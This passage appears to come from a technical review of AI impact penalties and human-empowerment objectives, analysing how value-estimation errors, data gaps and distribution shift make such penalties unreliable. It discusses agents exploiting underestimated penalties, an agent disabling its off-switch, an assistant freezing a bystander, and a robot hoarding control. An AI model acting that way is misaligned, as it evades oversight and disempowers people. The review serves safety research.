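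An unrestricted search for the best midpoint $w$ tends to pick states whose values are overestimated. Park and colleagues therefore use only midpoints from the same logged run, which made the method work on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. The order of training also matters because the accuracy of a long-range estimate depends on the shorter estimates it combines. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeatedly halves each logged stretch and trains on the shortest pieces first.

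Divide and conquer goes wrong when outcomes are random. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, give the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to place A or place B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. At γ = 0.99 the true value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{11} = 0.938.$$

The method gives 0.980, the value of a guaranteed two-step trip, because it treats every transition in the log as one that the agent can choose. It therefore learns the value of the luckiest route, and more data doesn't help.

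This error is worse for an impact penalty than the example suggests, because it can hide a loss of reachability. Suppose the goal is unreachable from B, and an action replaces a two-step route that always reached the goal with the teleporter. True reachability falls from 0.98 to 0.49, but divide and conquer gives 0.98 before and after the action, so a penalty based on it would be zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues repair the method by adding the one-step target it was meant to replace. A one-step target averages over the possible next states, so it handles chance correctly, while the products still propagate values over long distances. Their version had the highest average success rate on 19 OGBench tasks, some of which have random outcomes. All of these methods work only when the reward is for reaching a goal, so they suit relative reachability and future-task rewards but not the arbitrary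 auxiliary rewards of AUP.

### What a short window leaves out

Most of these methods shorten the chain of estimates in some way. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can destroy information that no amount of data or computation brings back. They construct three small worlds in which a learner sees only windows of $H$ steps:

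- **A hidden commitment:** the agent's first choice decides the reward at the end, but every window the learner sees begins after the choice and looks the same either way.
- **A delayed penalty:** a greedy action pays 1 on each step, and taking it even once leads to a large loss after the window ends.
- **Merged states:** the two choices lead to different states, but the learner's description of them is identical until the last step.

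The second example also applies to discounting. Suppose the greedy action gives a reward of 1 on each of 1,001 steps and then a reward of −2,000. The rewards sum to −999. At γ = 0.99, however, the gains are worth about 100 and the loss less than 0.1, so the agent chooses the greedy action. Its value function may estimate the discounted sum perfectly, but that sum is the wrong measure of long-term impact.

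The first example supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. One-step learning uses the shortest windows, but it would solve that task if the log included the first step and the states recorded the choice, because bootstrapping would pass the final reward back from window to window. So the errors come more from ignoring the future beyond the window, or from states that leave out something important, than from short windows themselves.

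Incomplete states are a realistic problem for learned penalties. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues' agents saw only the 25 by 25 squares centred on them. If an action sets off a change outside that view, two boards with very different futures can look identical to the agent, and a longer horizon won't help it tell them apart.

### Sources of error compared

An error's direction matters as much as its size, because a method that overestimates what remains attainable after a harmful action will penalize that action too little.

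| Method | Main sources of long-run error | Effect of a longer horizon | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step learning | A small misfit at every step, which the training loss hides | Worst-case error grows with 1/(1−γ), random error with roughly its square root | Too high from taking maxima, too low from shrinkage or unfinished training |
| n-step learning from logs | Fewer misfits, but also the poor actions in the log | Misfits grow more slowly, while the bias from poor actions grows with the horizon | Too low |
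| Step-by-step model rollouts | Errors in the model, chance and limited computation | Worst-case error grows with 1/(1−γ)², and each rollout needs more steps | Either |
| Short rollout plus a learned value | Model errors for n steps, then the errors of the value | A share γⁿ of the value's error remains, which approaches all of it | Mostly that of the learned value |
| Universal horizon model | Long predictions inherit errors from shorter ones | The cap limits these errors, and a learned value covers the rest | Either |
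| Divide and conquer | A misfit at every join, and chance treated as choice | Few rounds of joining, but lucky routes stay overvalued | Too high when outcomes are random |

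## What happens when the world differs from the training data?

In the combination-lock experiments, the learned values were wrong over long distances even though the training data covered every state and action evenly. Real data also have gaps, such as missing states or available actions that were never recorded, and the world may change after training ends. An agent that trains against a learned penalty may also learn to act where the penalty is wrongly low.

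### States missing from the data

Because a bootstrapped value depends on the value of the next state, a gap in the data can also make the values wrong for states that the data do contain. Suppose a log records a robot stepping into a storeroom, for no reward, and then ends. At γ = 0.9, the value of stepping in should be 0.9 times the value of being inside, but the log doesn't determine the value of being inside. A network fits the log perfectly if it assigns 0 to both, or if it assigns 9 to stepping in and 10 to being inside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains more generally that incomplete data allow infinitely many value functions, so the training loss can be close to zero while the values are badly wrong.

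A more flexible network doesn't solve the problem of errors in states missing from the training data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted curves to exact samples of a known value function. The more flexible curve passed through every sample but was further from the true values between samples than the less flexible one.

Tables have the same problem in a simpler form. In the relative-reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues started with a reachability of 0 between any two different states and updated it only from transitions the agent had made. The table therefore omits any route the agent has never seen. If the agent bricks up a back staircase it has never used, the upper floor's reachability in the table doesn't change, so there is no penalty. The table can also make the penalty too large. If the agent blocks the front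 staircase, it receives a penalty as if it had cut off the upper floor, although the back staircase is still open.

The SafeLife experiments probably had gaps of this kind. Turner and colleagues divided the encoder's 100,000 steps of random exploration equally among the training levels, or 12,500 steps per level with eight levels and about 3,100 with 32. A random agent seldom builds a pattern or gets far across a board, so the encoder saw few of the board states that a competent agent would later produce. The auxiliary Q-network also learned from one agent and was then used to evaluate another with a different goal.

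Side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels. Thinner coverage would explain this, but so would the agent having less practice at its task on each level, and the experiment can't separate the two. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single number can't describe many different levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn. But even when every episode took place on a new level, an encoding of 16 numbers seemed able to reduce side effects substantially without lowering reward.

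### Actions that nobody tried

Q-learning also tends to overestimate value when actions are poorly known, because its target uses the highest estimate among them. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. That average falls to 0.85 with three actions and 0.56 with two.

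The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if $m$ actions have equal true values, and the errors average zero across the actions with an average square of $C$, then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this is a third. The overestimate shrinks when the actions differ in value. With two actions whose true values are three standard deviations apart, it averages less than 0.01.

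Bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. If every state offers ten equally good actions and each estimate has a fresh error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias $b$ satisfies $b = \gamma(b + 1.54\sigma)$, so

$$b = \frac{1.54\,\gamma\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Errors of 0.01 therefore inflate values by 0.5 at γ = 0.97 and by 3.8 at γ = 0.996. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derives separate bounds for positive and negative errors and finds that taking the maximum over actions can amplify the positive ones.

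Untried actions make this worse because their estimates have the largest errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with a choice between two slot-machine arms, one of which never appears in the data. The researchers trained an ensemble of separate models to predict the payouts, and the models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried arm as for the other. An agent that is still exploring would soon try an overrated action and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed log can't test its estimates this way.

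This kind of overestimation is common in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues found it in a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games without any randomness. In some games, the agent's score fell just as the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the action it rates highest and an older copy to estimate that action's value, so an error in the choice is less likely to recur in the value. Ten years later, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reported that Double DQN still overestimated in nearly all of 57 Atari games. Training two separate value estimates reduced the overestimation in 42 of them. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the maximum in the update with a set of constraints.

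Errors in the value estimates can make an impact penalty too low. Suppose that doing nothing preserves one good option, worth 1, while a harmful action replaces it with ten poor options, each worth 0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate after the harmful action averages 0.77. The measured loss averages 0.23, although the true loss is 1.

The SafeLife penalty is probably less exposed to this. Turner and colleagues learned the auxiliary Q-values with a modified PPO, which evaluates the actions that the current policy takes rather than the highest-rated ones. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested the difference by adding random noise to both kinds of target. The noise pushed Q-learning's estimates above the optimal values but had little effect on estimates that followed the policy. But such estimates measure what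 the auxiliary policy would achieve, not the most the agent could achieve. If that policy never learned to use a pattern, destroying the pattern won't lower the policy's value.

### When the world changes after training

Values can also become wrong even if the training data were complete. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a grid whose obstacles stand still during training, then move one square at every step after it. The agent sees familiar positions and has the same actions, but those actions now have different results.

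An impact penalty based on outdated values can miss the loss of an option that was redundant during training but has since become essential. Suppose an agent can reach an island by a bridge in five steps or by a ferry in six, and γ = 0.99. The island's reachability is $0.99^5$, or 0.95. After training, a flood destroys the bridge, and the agent then considers scrapping the ferry. Under the old values, the island would still be five steps away, so the penalty is zero, even though reachability would actually drop from 0.94 to 0.

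A rollout would make the same mistake if its world model still contained the bridge, but a world model is easier to repair than a stored value function. Once somebody notices the flood, they can delete one transition, and every later simulation will reflect the change, although the policies used in the simulations may need retraining. A stored value function is wrong for every state from which the best route crossed the bridge, and one-step updates correct these values only gradually.

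Some learning rules can't correct them at all. To learn attainable values, Krakovna and colleagues used an update that keeps the larger of the old value and the new estimate:

$$V_i(x) \leftarrow \max\left(V_i(x),\; r_i(x) + \gamma V_i(y)\right),$$

where $y$ is a state that the agent has reached from $x$ in one step. This works in a gridworld with fixed rules, because breaking a vase leads to a different state with its own value. If the rules change so that a route closes, however, the old value remains in place forever.

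The SafeLife experiments haven't tested what happens when the world differs from the training data. For the random-growth task, Turner and colleagues trained the encoder and the auxiliary network on boards with and without random growth, so the network had already been trained on boards with spawners when the agent began to train against it.

### An agent that learns where the penalty is too low

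The errors described so far arise by accident, but training also pushes an agent toward actions whose penalty is underestimated. Training favors actions with a high task reward and a low estimated penalty, and an estimate may be low because the action is harmless or because the network is wrong. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in ordinary decision analysis, where the option people choose for having the best estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

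Suppose an agent can do its task in one careful way or nine harmful ways. The network correctly estimates the careful way's penalty as 0.5. Each harmful way should have a penalty of 2, but the network's estimates for these have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any particular harmful way has only a 7% chance of appearing safer than the careful one. The chance that at least one of the nine does is 46%, and with a hundred harmful ways it is over 99%. A penalty could therefore be accurate enough for an agent that considers a few plans but fail for an agent that searches through many.

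The closest evidence comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent must keep a separately measured cost, such as collisions, below a limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared learned cost estimates with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes. In two standard methods, the estimates were consistently too low during training, so actions that broke the limit appeared safe and the agents chose them. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same problem in another method.

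Gao and colleagues' remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited recently and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. This greatly reduced violations without much loss of reward. But in these studies, the environment provides a cost signal whenever something goes wrong. An impact penalty has no such signal, because it is meant to measure damage that nobody listed in advance.

In SafeLife, the agent had 3.9 million steps to find errors in an auxiliary network that could no longer change. Side effects stayed below those of plain PPO, so there is no sign that this ruined the penalty. However, the penalty's weight never exceeded 0.1 in the main experiments, so the agent had little to gain by exploiting the network's errors. It would have more to gain under a stronger penalty. Retraining the network on the finished agent's own experience and comparing the old penalties with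 the new ones would show how much the agent had exploited the errors.

Freezing a network can also preserve a temporary error. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, estimates jumped by more than 10% and later recovered in most DQN training runs on 57 Atari games. These jumps may not be visible in the training loss. If training stopped during a jump, the penalty would keep using the wrong values.

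### Which errors cancel?

Like errors that build up over a long horizon, errors from gaps in the data affect a penalty only if they differ between acting and doing nothing. For AUP, write the estimate for action $a$ as

$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s) + e(s,a),$$

where $c(s)$ is an error common to all actions in that state and $e(s,a)$ is the rest. The estimated difference between acting and doing nothing is then

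$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing) + e(s,a) - e(s,\varnothing).$$

An error shared by every estimate cancels out, so the penalty doesn't change if an unfamiliar room makes them all 20 points too high. The same cancellation explains why, as van Hasselt and colleagues note, overestimating all actions equally wouldn't change which one an agent prefers.

The action-dependent errors remain in the difference between the two values. If these errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This is 0.45σ for a correlation of 0.9, but 1.41σ for independent errors, which is more than the error in either value alone. Gaps in the data lower the correlation, for instance when the agent has rarely tried a no-op.

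The original version of AUP also divides the difference by the value of doing nothing, so an error shared by both estimates matters again. If acting has a value of 50 and doing nothing has a value of 100, the scaled penalty is 0.5. Adding 100 to both estimates leaves the difference at 50 but doubles the divisor, so the penalty falls to 0.25. If both estimates are instead twice as large as they should be, the scaled penalty is correct, but the unscaled penalty is twice as large as it should be. Relative reachability compares two different states, so its errors cancel only if they are similar in both.

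Turner and colleagues suggest learning the advantage over inaction directly, instead of learning two large values and subtracting them. This could help a good deal, because at γ = 0.97 the values can be as high as 33, while an action that the agent can undo in one step changes them by at most 1. An error of 3% of the range in a single value is as large as the most such an action can change it.

### Why pessimism doesn't guarantee caution

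The usual remedy for gaps in the data is to lower value estimates where data are scarce. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as subtracting from each Q-value a term $\Gamma(s,a)$ that is small for state-action pairs common in the data and large for rare ones. An agent that maximises the reduced values avoids actions with little data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related correction to value functions that serve many tasks at once, similar to those needed for a set of auxiliary rewards.

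But an impact penalty subtracts one pessimistic value from another:

$$\left[Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\right] - \left[\Gamma(s,a) - \Gamma(s,\varnothing)\right].$$

The result depends on which of the two deductions is larger and on whether the action destroys or creates options. In the following examples, the true difference is always 60, and estimates can't fall below zero.

| Situation | True values (action, no-op) | Deductions (action, no-op) | Estimated difference |
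|---|---|---|---|
| The action destroys options and is rare in the data | 20, 80 | 15, 5 | 70 |
| The action destroys options, and the no-op is rare | 20, 80 | 5, 50 | 15 |
| The action gives the agent new options and is rare | 80, 20 | 60, 5 | 5 |
| The action destroys options, and both are rare | 20, 80 | 80, 80 | 0 |

Pessimism makes the penalty more cautious only in the first row. The second row is realistic because a working agent seldom does nothing. In the third, the agent might be disabling its off-switch for the first time, and pessimism about this new action hides most of the gain in power that AUP is meant to penalise. In the last row, the deductions reduce both estimates to zero, as in the relative-reachability table, where unseen routes are treated as nonexistent.

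A cautious penalty needs a high estimate of the difference between the value of doing nothing and the value of acting. One way to get it is to train an ensemble of value functions, calculate the difference separately for each member, and add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. Suppose five members give doing nothing values of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, and acting values of 15, 17, 20, 23 and 25. The differences are 55, 58, 60, 62 and 65, and their average plus two standard deviations is about 67. Subtracting the lowest value for acting from the highest value for doing nothing would give 75, because the two values come from different members and the errors that each member's estimates share don't cancel.

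Constrained reinforcement learning already uses upper estimates of this kind. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) judges safety by the average of several cost estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation, even though this rules out some policies. For an impact penalty, the drawback would be a stronger bias towards inaction, because the penalty would rise for every unfamiliar action but stay at zero for the no-op.

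### Ensembles, broader data and continued learning

An ensemble can reveal gaps in the data only if its members make different mistakes. According to *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the members' estimates can become too similar when they train on the same targets. Nagarajan and colleagues found that sharing layers between two value estimates increased overestimation, but that fully separate networks often underestimated. Giving each network its own data lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. Averaging is more dependable for reducing random error. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), averaging several Q-functions before taking the maximum makes the overestimation bias inversely proportional to the number of Q-functions.

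*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tested ensembles of world models on 12 simulated walking and running tasks. The average score rose from 66 with five models to 72 with 20 and 80 with 100. A small deduction for disagreement between the models made almost no difference, while the largest deduction tested reduced the score to 57. The method was among the best on 5 of 7 datasets that covered a moderate range of behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 narrow datasets from fairly competent agents.

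These scores depend partly on settings that the researchers chose for each dataset by testing agents in the real task. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) shows that this practice is common and makes published results hard to compare. In the paper's own tests, which limited the number of such trials, no existing method did well on all nine datasets. A designer can't use such trials to tune an estimate of effects ten years away, because each trial would take ten years.

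Broader data should help, but breadth alone isn't enough. When Turner and colleagues added SafeLife levels, they kept the total number of training steps the same, so each level got fewer. The additional data must also include no-ops, where the agent does nothing. More data of the same sort may add nothing. In Nidadala and Guthi's example of merged states, you couldn't tell which choice was better even from an infinite log if it never included the later states that distinguish the choices.

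Continued learning addresses changed dynamics and exploitation most directly, because the agent collects new data where it acts. Turner and colleagues propose training the auxiliary values and the task policy together, which would require off-policy learning. The penalty would then change while the agent was adapting to it, which could make training less stable. An agent also can't safely learn everything this way. The slot-machine agent in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* does well because it briefly tries the unknown arm and goes back if the payouts are poor. An agent that tries an unknown action to learn whether it is irreversible may not be able to go back.

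## Whose options does the value function measure?

Even with perfect data, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability would measure only what the agent itself can attain. Suppose a maintenance robot works in a building with electronic locks that it can open by radio but the people there can't open. It locks the workshop to keep the dust out. The robot can undo this in one step, so at γ = 0.99 no state's reachability for the robot falls by more than 1%, and the AUP penalty is at most 1% of its maximum. For a person standing five steps from the workshop, the workshop's reachability falls from 0.95 to 0.

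Adding goals that involve people doesn't fix this. The robot could still achieve "someone is in the workshop" by unlocking the door and waiting, so that goal also keeps nearly all its value.

Both measures also penalise the robot for giving people its only access code and deleting its own copy. This lets people enter every room but leaves the robot unable to open any door. AUP's penalty comes close to its maximum if most of the auxiliary rewards lie behind those doors.

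### When are the agent's options a fair proxy?

The agent's options track people's options when the agent and people depend on the same things and would find the same losses hard to repair. Nobody can mend a shattered vase, so its loss shows up in the robot's values as it would in a person's. But if a change takes the robot one step to undo and a person 200, then at γ = 0.99 the largest possible penalty is 1% of the maximum by the robot's measure and 87% by the person's. The agent's options should therefore become a worse proxy for people's options as agents become more capable, because they can undo more things that people can't.

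Measuring the agent's own options can still detect harm to a person when the two compete for control of something, because the person's loss is then the agent's gain. AUP detects this harm because it penalises gains as well as losses, while relative reachability misses it because it counts only losses.

### Borrowing other agents' value functions

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, keep the general approach but change whose values it uses. Their agent acts alone until it finishes, and then others act in the world it leaves behind. The agent has a set of possible value functions $V$ for those others, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. On reaching a final state $s'$, it receives

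$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),$$

and before that only the first term, its own task reward $r_1$ times $\alpha_1$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of its own reward against everyone else's. The value functions may belong to different people, or they may be guesses about one person whose aims are unknown. Without discounting, the plain future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is the special case in which every $V$ is the agent's own optimal value function.

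This formula also rewards the agent for helping. To discourage only harm, one can replace $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Another version uses the lowest $V(s')$ in the set instead of the average to guard against rare disasters.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld where agents make a box by collecting wood and a hammer and using the only key to a factory. In the first experiment, two agents, both trained with Q-learning, used the world in turn. When the weight $\alpha_2$ was 0, the first agent left with the key. As the weight increased, it returned the key, and eventually it carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent.

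In a second experiment, both agents acted at the same time. The second agent followed a fixed script, and the first received a share of the second's rewards directly, without a value function.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
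| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and the second gains 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once the first agent gives the second a weight of 1/90, or 0.011. A very small weight therefore produces most of the benefit. Large weights can make the agent impose on third parties. In one example, an agent loses 20 whenever somebody crosses its garden. With a weight of 10 on that agent, the acting agent gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

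The value functions need not be optimal. If they describe what people will probably do, they forecast people's welfare, not their option value, so closing a library that nobody visits would not count as a loss. It is also unclear where a realistic set of value functions would come from. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave open both this problem and the old one of comparing different people's rewards.

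### Measuring a person's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) avoid both problems by ignoring what people want and measuring how many different goals a person could attain. A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The value of a goal is roughly the probability of reaching it, which has the same scale for everybody.

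The robot begins with a model of each person $h$. For every goal the person might have, the model assigns values to the person's actions:

$$Q^m_h(s,g,a_h) = \mathbb{E}\,\min_{a_r}\,\mathbb{E}\left[U_h(s',g) + \gamma_h V^m_h(s',g)\right],$$

where $U_h$ is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and $a_r$ is the robot's action. The first average is over what the person expects other people to do. The minimum means that the modelled person expects the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. This isn't meant to be realistic. It gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons, because a commitment rules out bad actions and lets people plan. The modelled person then acts partly from habit and partly by a softmax rule, which usually chooses actions with high values but sometimes makes mistakes.

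A second value function, $V^e_h(s,g)$, estimates how likely the person is to succeed, given this behaviour and the robot's real policy. The person's power in bits is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s), \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_g V^e_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

A person who can choose among $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ is set to 2, which favours reliable outcomes. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes gives $X_h = 2$, or 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives $X_h = 4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, or 0 bits.

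The robot's own reward combines everyone's power, and its value function adds up that reward over time:

$$U_r(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}, \qquad V_r(s) = U_r(s) + \gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\,V_r(s').$$

Because $X_h$ enters as a negative power, people with few options count most. The exponent $\eta$, slightly above 1, discourages sacrificing power at one time for power at another. The robot chooses actions with probability proportional to $(-Q_r(s,a_r))^{-\beta_r}$. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action with twice the expected disempowerment is 32 times less likely. This rule deliberately leaves some chance of choosing lower-scoring actions, because the measure probably misses something important about power and a strict maximiser would exploit the omission.

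In small worlds where no state recurs, one can compute all of this exactly by working backwards from the end. Otherwise the robot has to learn it in two phases. It first learns $Q^m_h$ for each person and goal. Then it holds the resulting behaviour fixed and learns $V^e_h$, $X_h$ and its own values together by bootstrapping. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less sure about the second, because the robot's policy changes people's power, which in turn changes the robot's reward.

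Their one learning experiment used tabular methods in a small gridworld. A locked door separated a person from a goal square, and only the robot could fetch the key. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it never learned which square the person wanted. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only one person, so it didn't test trade-offs between people, and the best action was the same for almost any goal.

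The measure also leaves out the robot's own power. In a worked example, the robot opens boxes of switches, some with labels people can read and others with labels only the robot can read. It hands over the ones people can read and keeps the rest, and so ends up with more control over the world than the person has, a gain that AUP would penalise.

### The 2026 revision

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from a list of axioms. The person's capability for a goal is now 1 once the goal is reached and 0 in any other final state, and everywhere else

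$$C^g_h(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,C^g_h(s').$$

This method makes one important change to Krakovna and colleagues' reachability by averaging over what the person would probably do instead of using the best possible policy. The method no longer assumes that people expect the worst from the robot, and it takes a model of human behaviour as given.

The remaining quantities are

$$I_h = \log_2\sum_g (C^g_h)^{\zeta}, \qquad P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

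$I_h$ is one person's power, $P$ is everyone's power at present, and $L$ is long-term power. Substituting one formula into the next shows that $-2^{-\eta P}$ has exactly the form of the 2025 reward. The new parameter $\rho$ controls aversion to uncertainty. With $\rho = 2$, a certain total disempowerment of 2 is better than an even chance of 1 or 3, while with $\rho = 1$ they are equally good. Only $\rho = 1$ gives a recursion,

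$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\,2^{-L(s')},$$

so anyone who wants to learn $L$ by ordinary bootstrapping has to give up the extra caution.

The revision also shows that the 2025 setting of $\xi = 1$ gives an individual little protection. Heitzig and Potham chose it so that no gain for another person could make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. That holds for one other person, but if two others go from two options to five each, the sum of $1/X_h$ falls by 0.6, which outweighs the 0.5 rise from the person who lost their choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains by up to $2^{\xi}-1$ others. For eight billion people, $\xi$ would have to be about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the fewest options.

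The 2026 paper works out toy cases by hand and includes no learning experiments. It leaves large-scale estimation to a companion paper.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Counting only some people's options also creates problems. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user in a space shared with a bystander.

They measure "empowerment", the mutual information between a person's actions and where the person ends up. It indicates how much knowing the action helps to predict the result. Someone who picks equally often among four moves that lead to four different squares has 2 bits, and someone boxed in on all sides has 0. An assistant with policy $\pi_A$ disempowers the bystander if

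$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0, \qquad J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(s_t),$$

where $E_B(s_t)$ is the bystander's empowerment at step $t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, here an assistant that acts at random. $J_B$ has the form of a value function with empowerment as the reward, so an agent could learn it by bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues instead estimated empowerment at each step from three-step rollouts in which everyone moved at random after the first action.

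The experiment used 400 generated layouts on 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. In each layout, one assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment and another learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

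| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the last row the layouts and the available actions are the same in both columns, so the difference between 27% and 96% comes from the assistants' policies. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other assistant's rollouts already assume a bystander who moves at random, so it has less reason to intervene. A measure based only on the layout, such as which squares connect to which, would give the same score in both cases.

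The other figures are harder to interpret. By the paper's definition, any drop in empowerment counts, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would score about 50%. Each row also has its own layouts, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row.

Using a random assistant as the baseline also matters. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. If the baseline were doing nothing, the assistant would be counted as having no effect.

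Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on 110 further layouts to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

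### A model of people enters every value

An agent that measures its own options can test its estimates by acting on them. To measure a person's options, it has to predict what that person would do to pursue goals they may never have had. Logs of human behaviour cover only the goals people pursued, and the agent can't collect the missing data by exploring.

Small errors in the model can reverse a decision. Suppose a robot can give someone either a simple tool, which makes 4 goals attainable in one step each, or a complicated one, which makes 16 goals attainable in 20 steps each. Any mistake ruins the attempt. If the model assumes the person makes mistakes on 1% of steps, then with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting the simple tool gives $X_h = 3.9$ and the complicated one gives 10.7. If the person really makes mistakes on 5% of steps, the figures are 3.6 and 2.1. The robot would hand over the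 complicated tool and leave the person with less power than the simple tool would have given.

The softmax model is just as sensitive. Heitzig and Potham show that a robot choosing how many options to give a person will offer about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With $\zeta = 2$, that is 19 options for $\beta_h = 3$ and 54 for $\beta_h = 4$. Even with the right parameters, the model may not give a unique prediction. In a two-state example, the equations for a person's behaviour have up to three solutions. If the modelled person expects to choose badly later, the good action looks less valuable now, so the model predicts that they will indeed choose badly.

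Ordinary estimation errors can also make powerless people look powerful, since $X_h$ adds up squared values over all goals. Suppose someone can attain 2 goals and has no chance at 10,000 others, but the network's estimates for those 10,000 are typically off by 0.05. The errors add $10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 25$, so $X_h$ is about 27 instead of 2. With $\xi = 1$, the person's term in the robot's reward shrinks from 0.5 to 0.04, and the robot would have little reason to help them even though they can attain very few goals.

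Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate world model, particularly of how people behave. They call for independent red-teaming of the whole approach.

### Would such an agent manage people?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that power is useful for nearly every final goal, which makes it attractive to give people power when their goals are unknown. But people also give up options on purpose, such as when they have children, sell a house or retire. An agent rewarded for keeping people's options open has a reason to interfere with such choices.

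Heitzig and Potham answer that the robot will eventually obey, because a choice it never carries out isn't a goal the person can attain. It may ask for confirmation first. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, then by the formula in the 2026 paper, the person's capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once more and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. Under the 2025 paper's formula, which doesn't discount the first round, the robot asks twice. These figures assume a robot that values only present power. One that also values later power has a reason to delay an irreversible step for longer.

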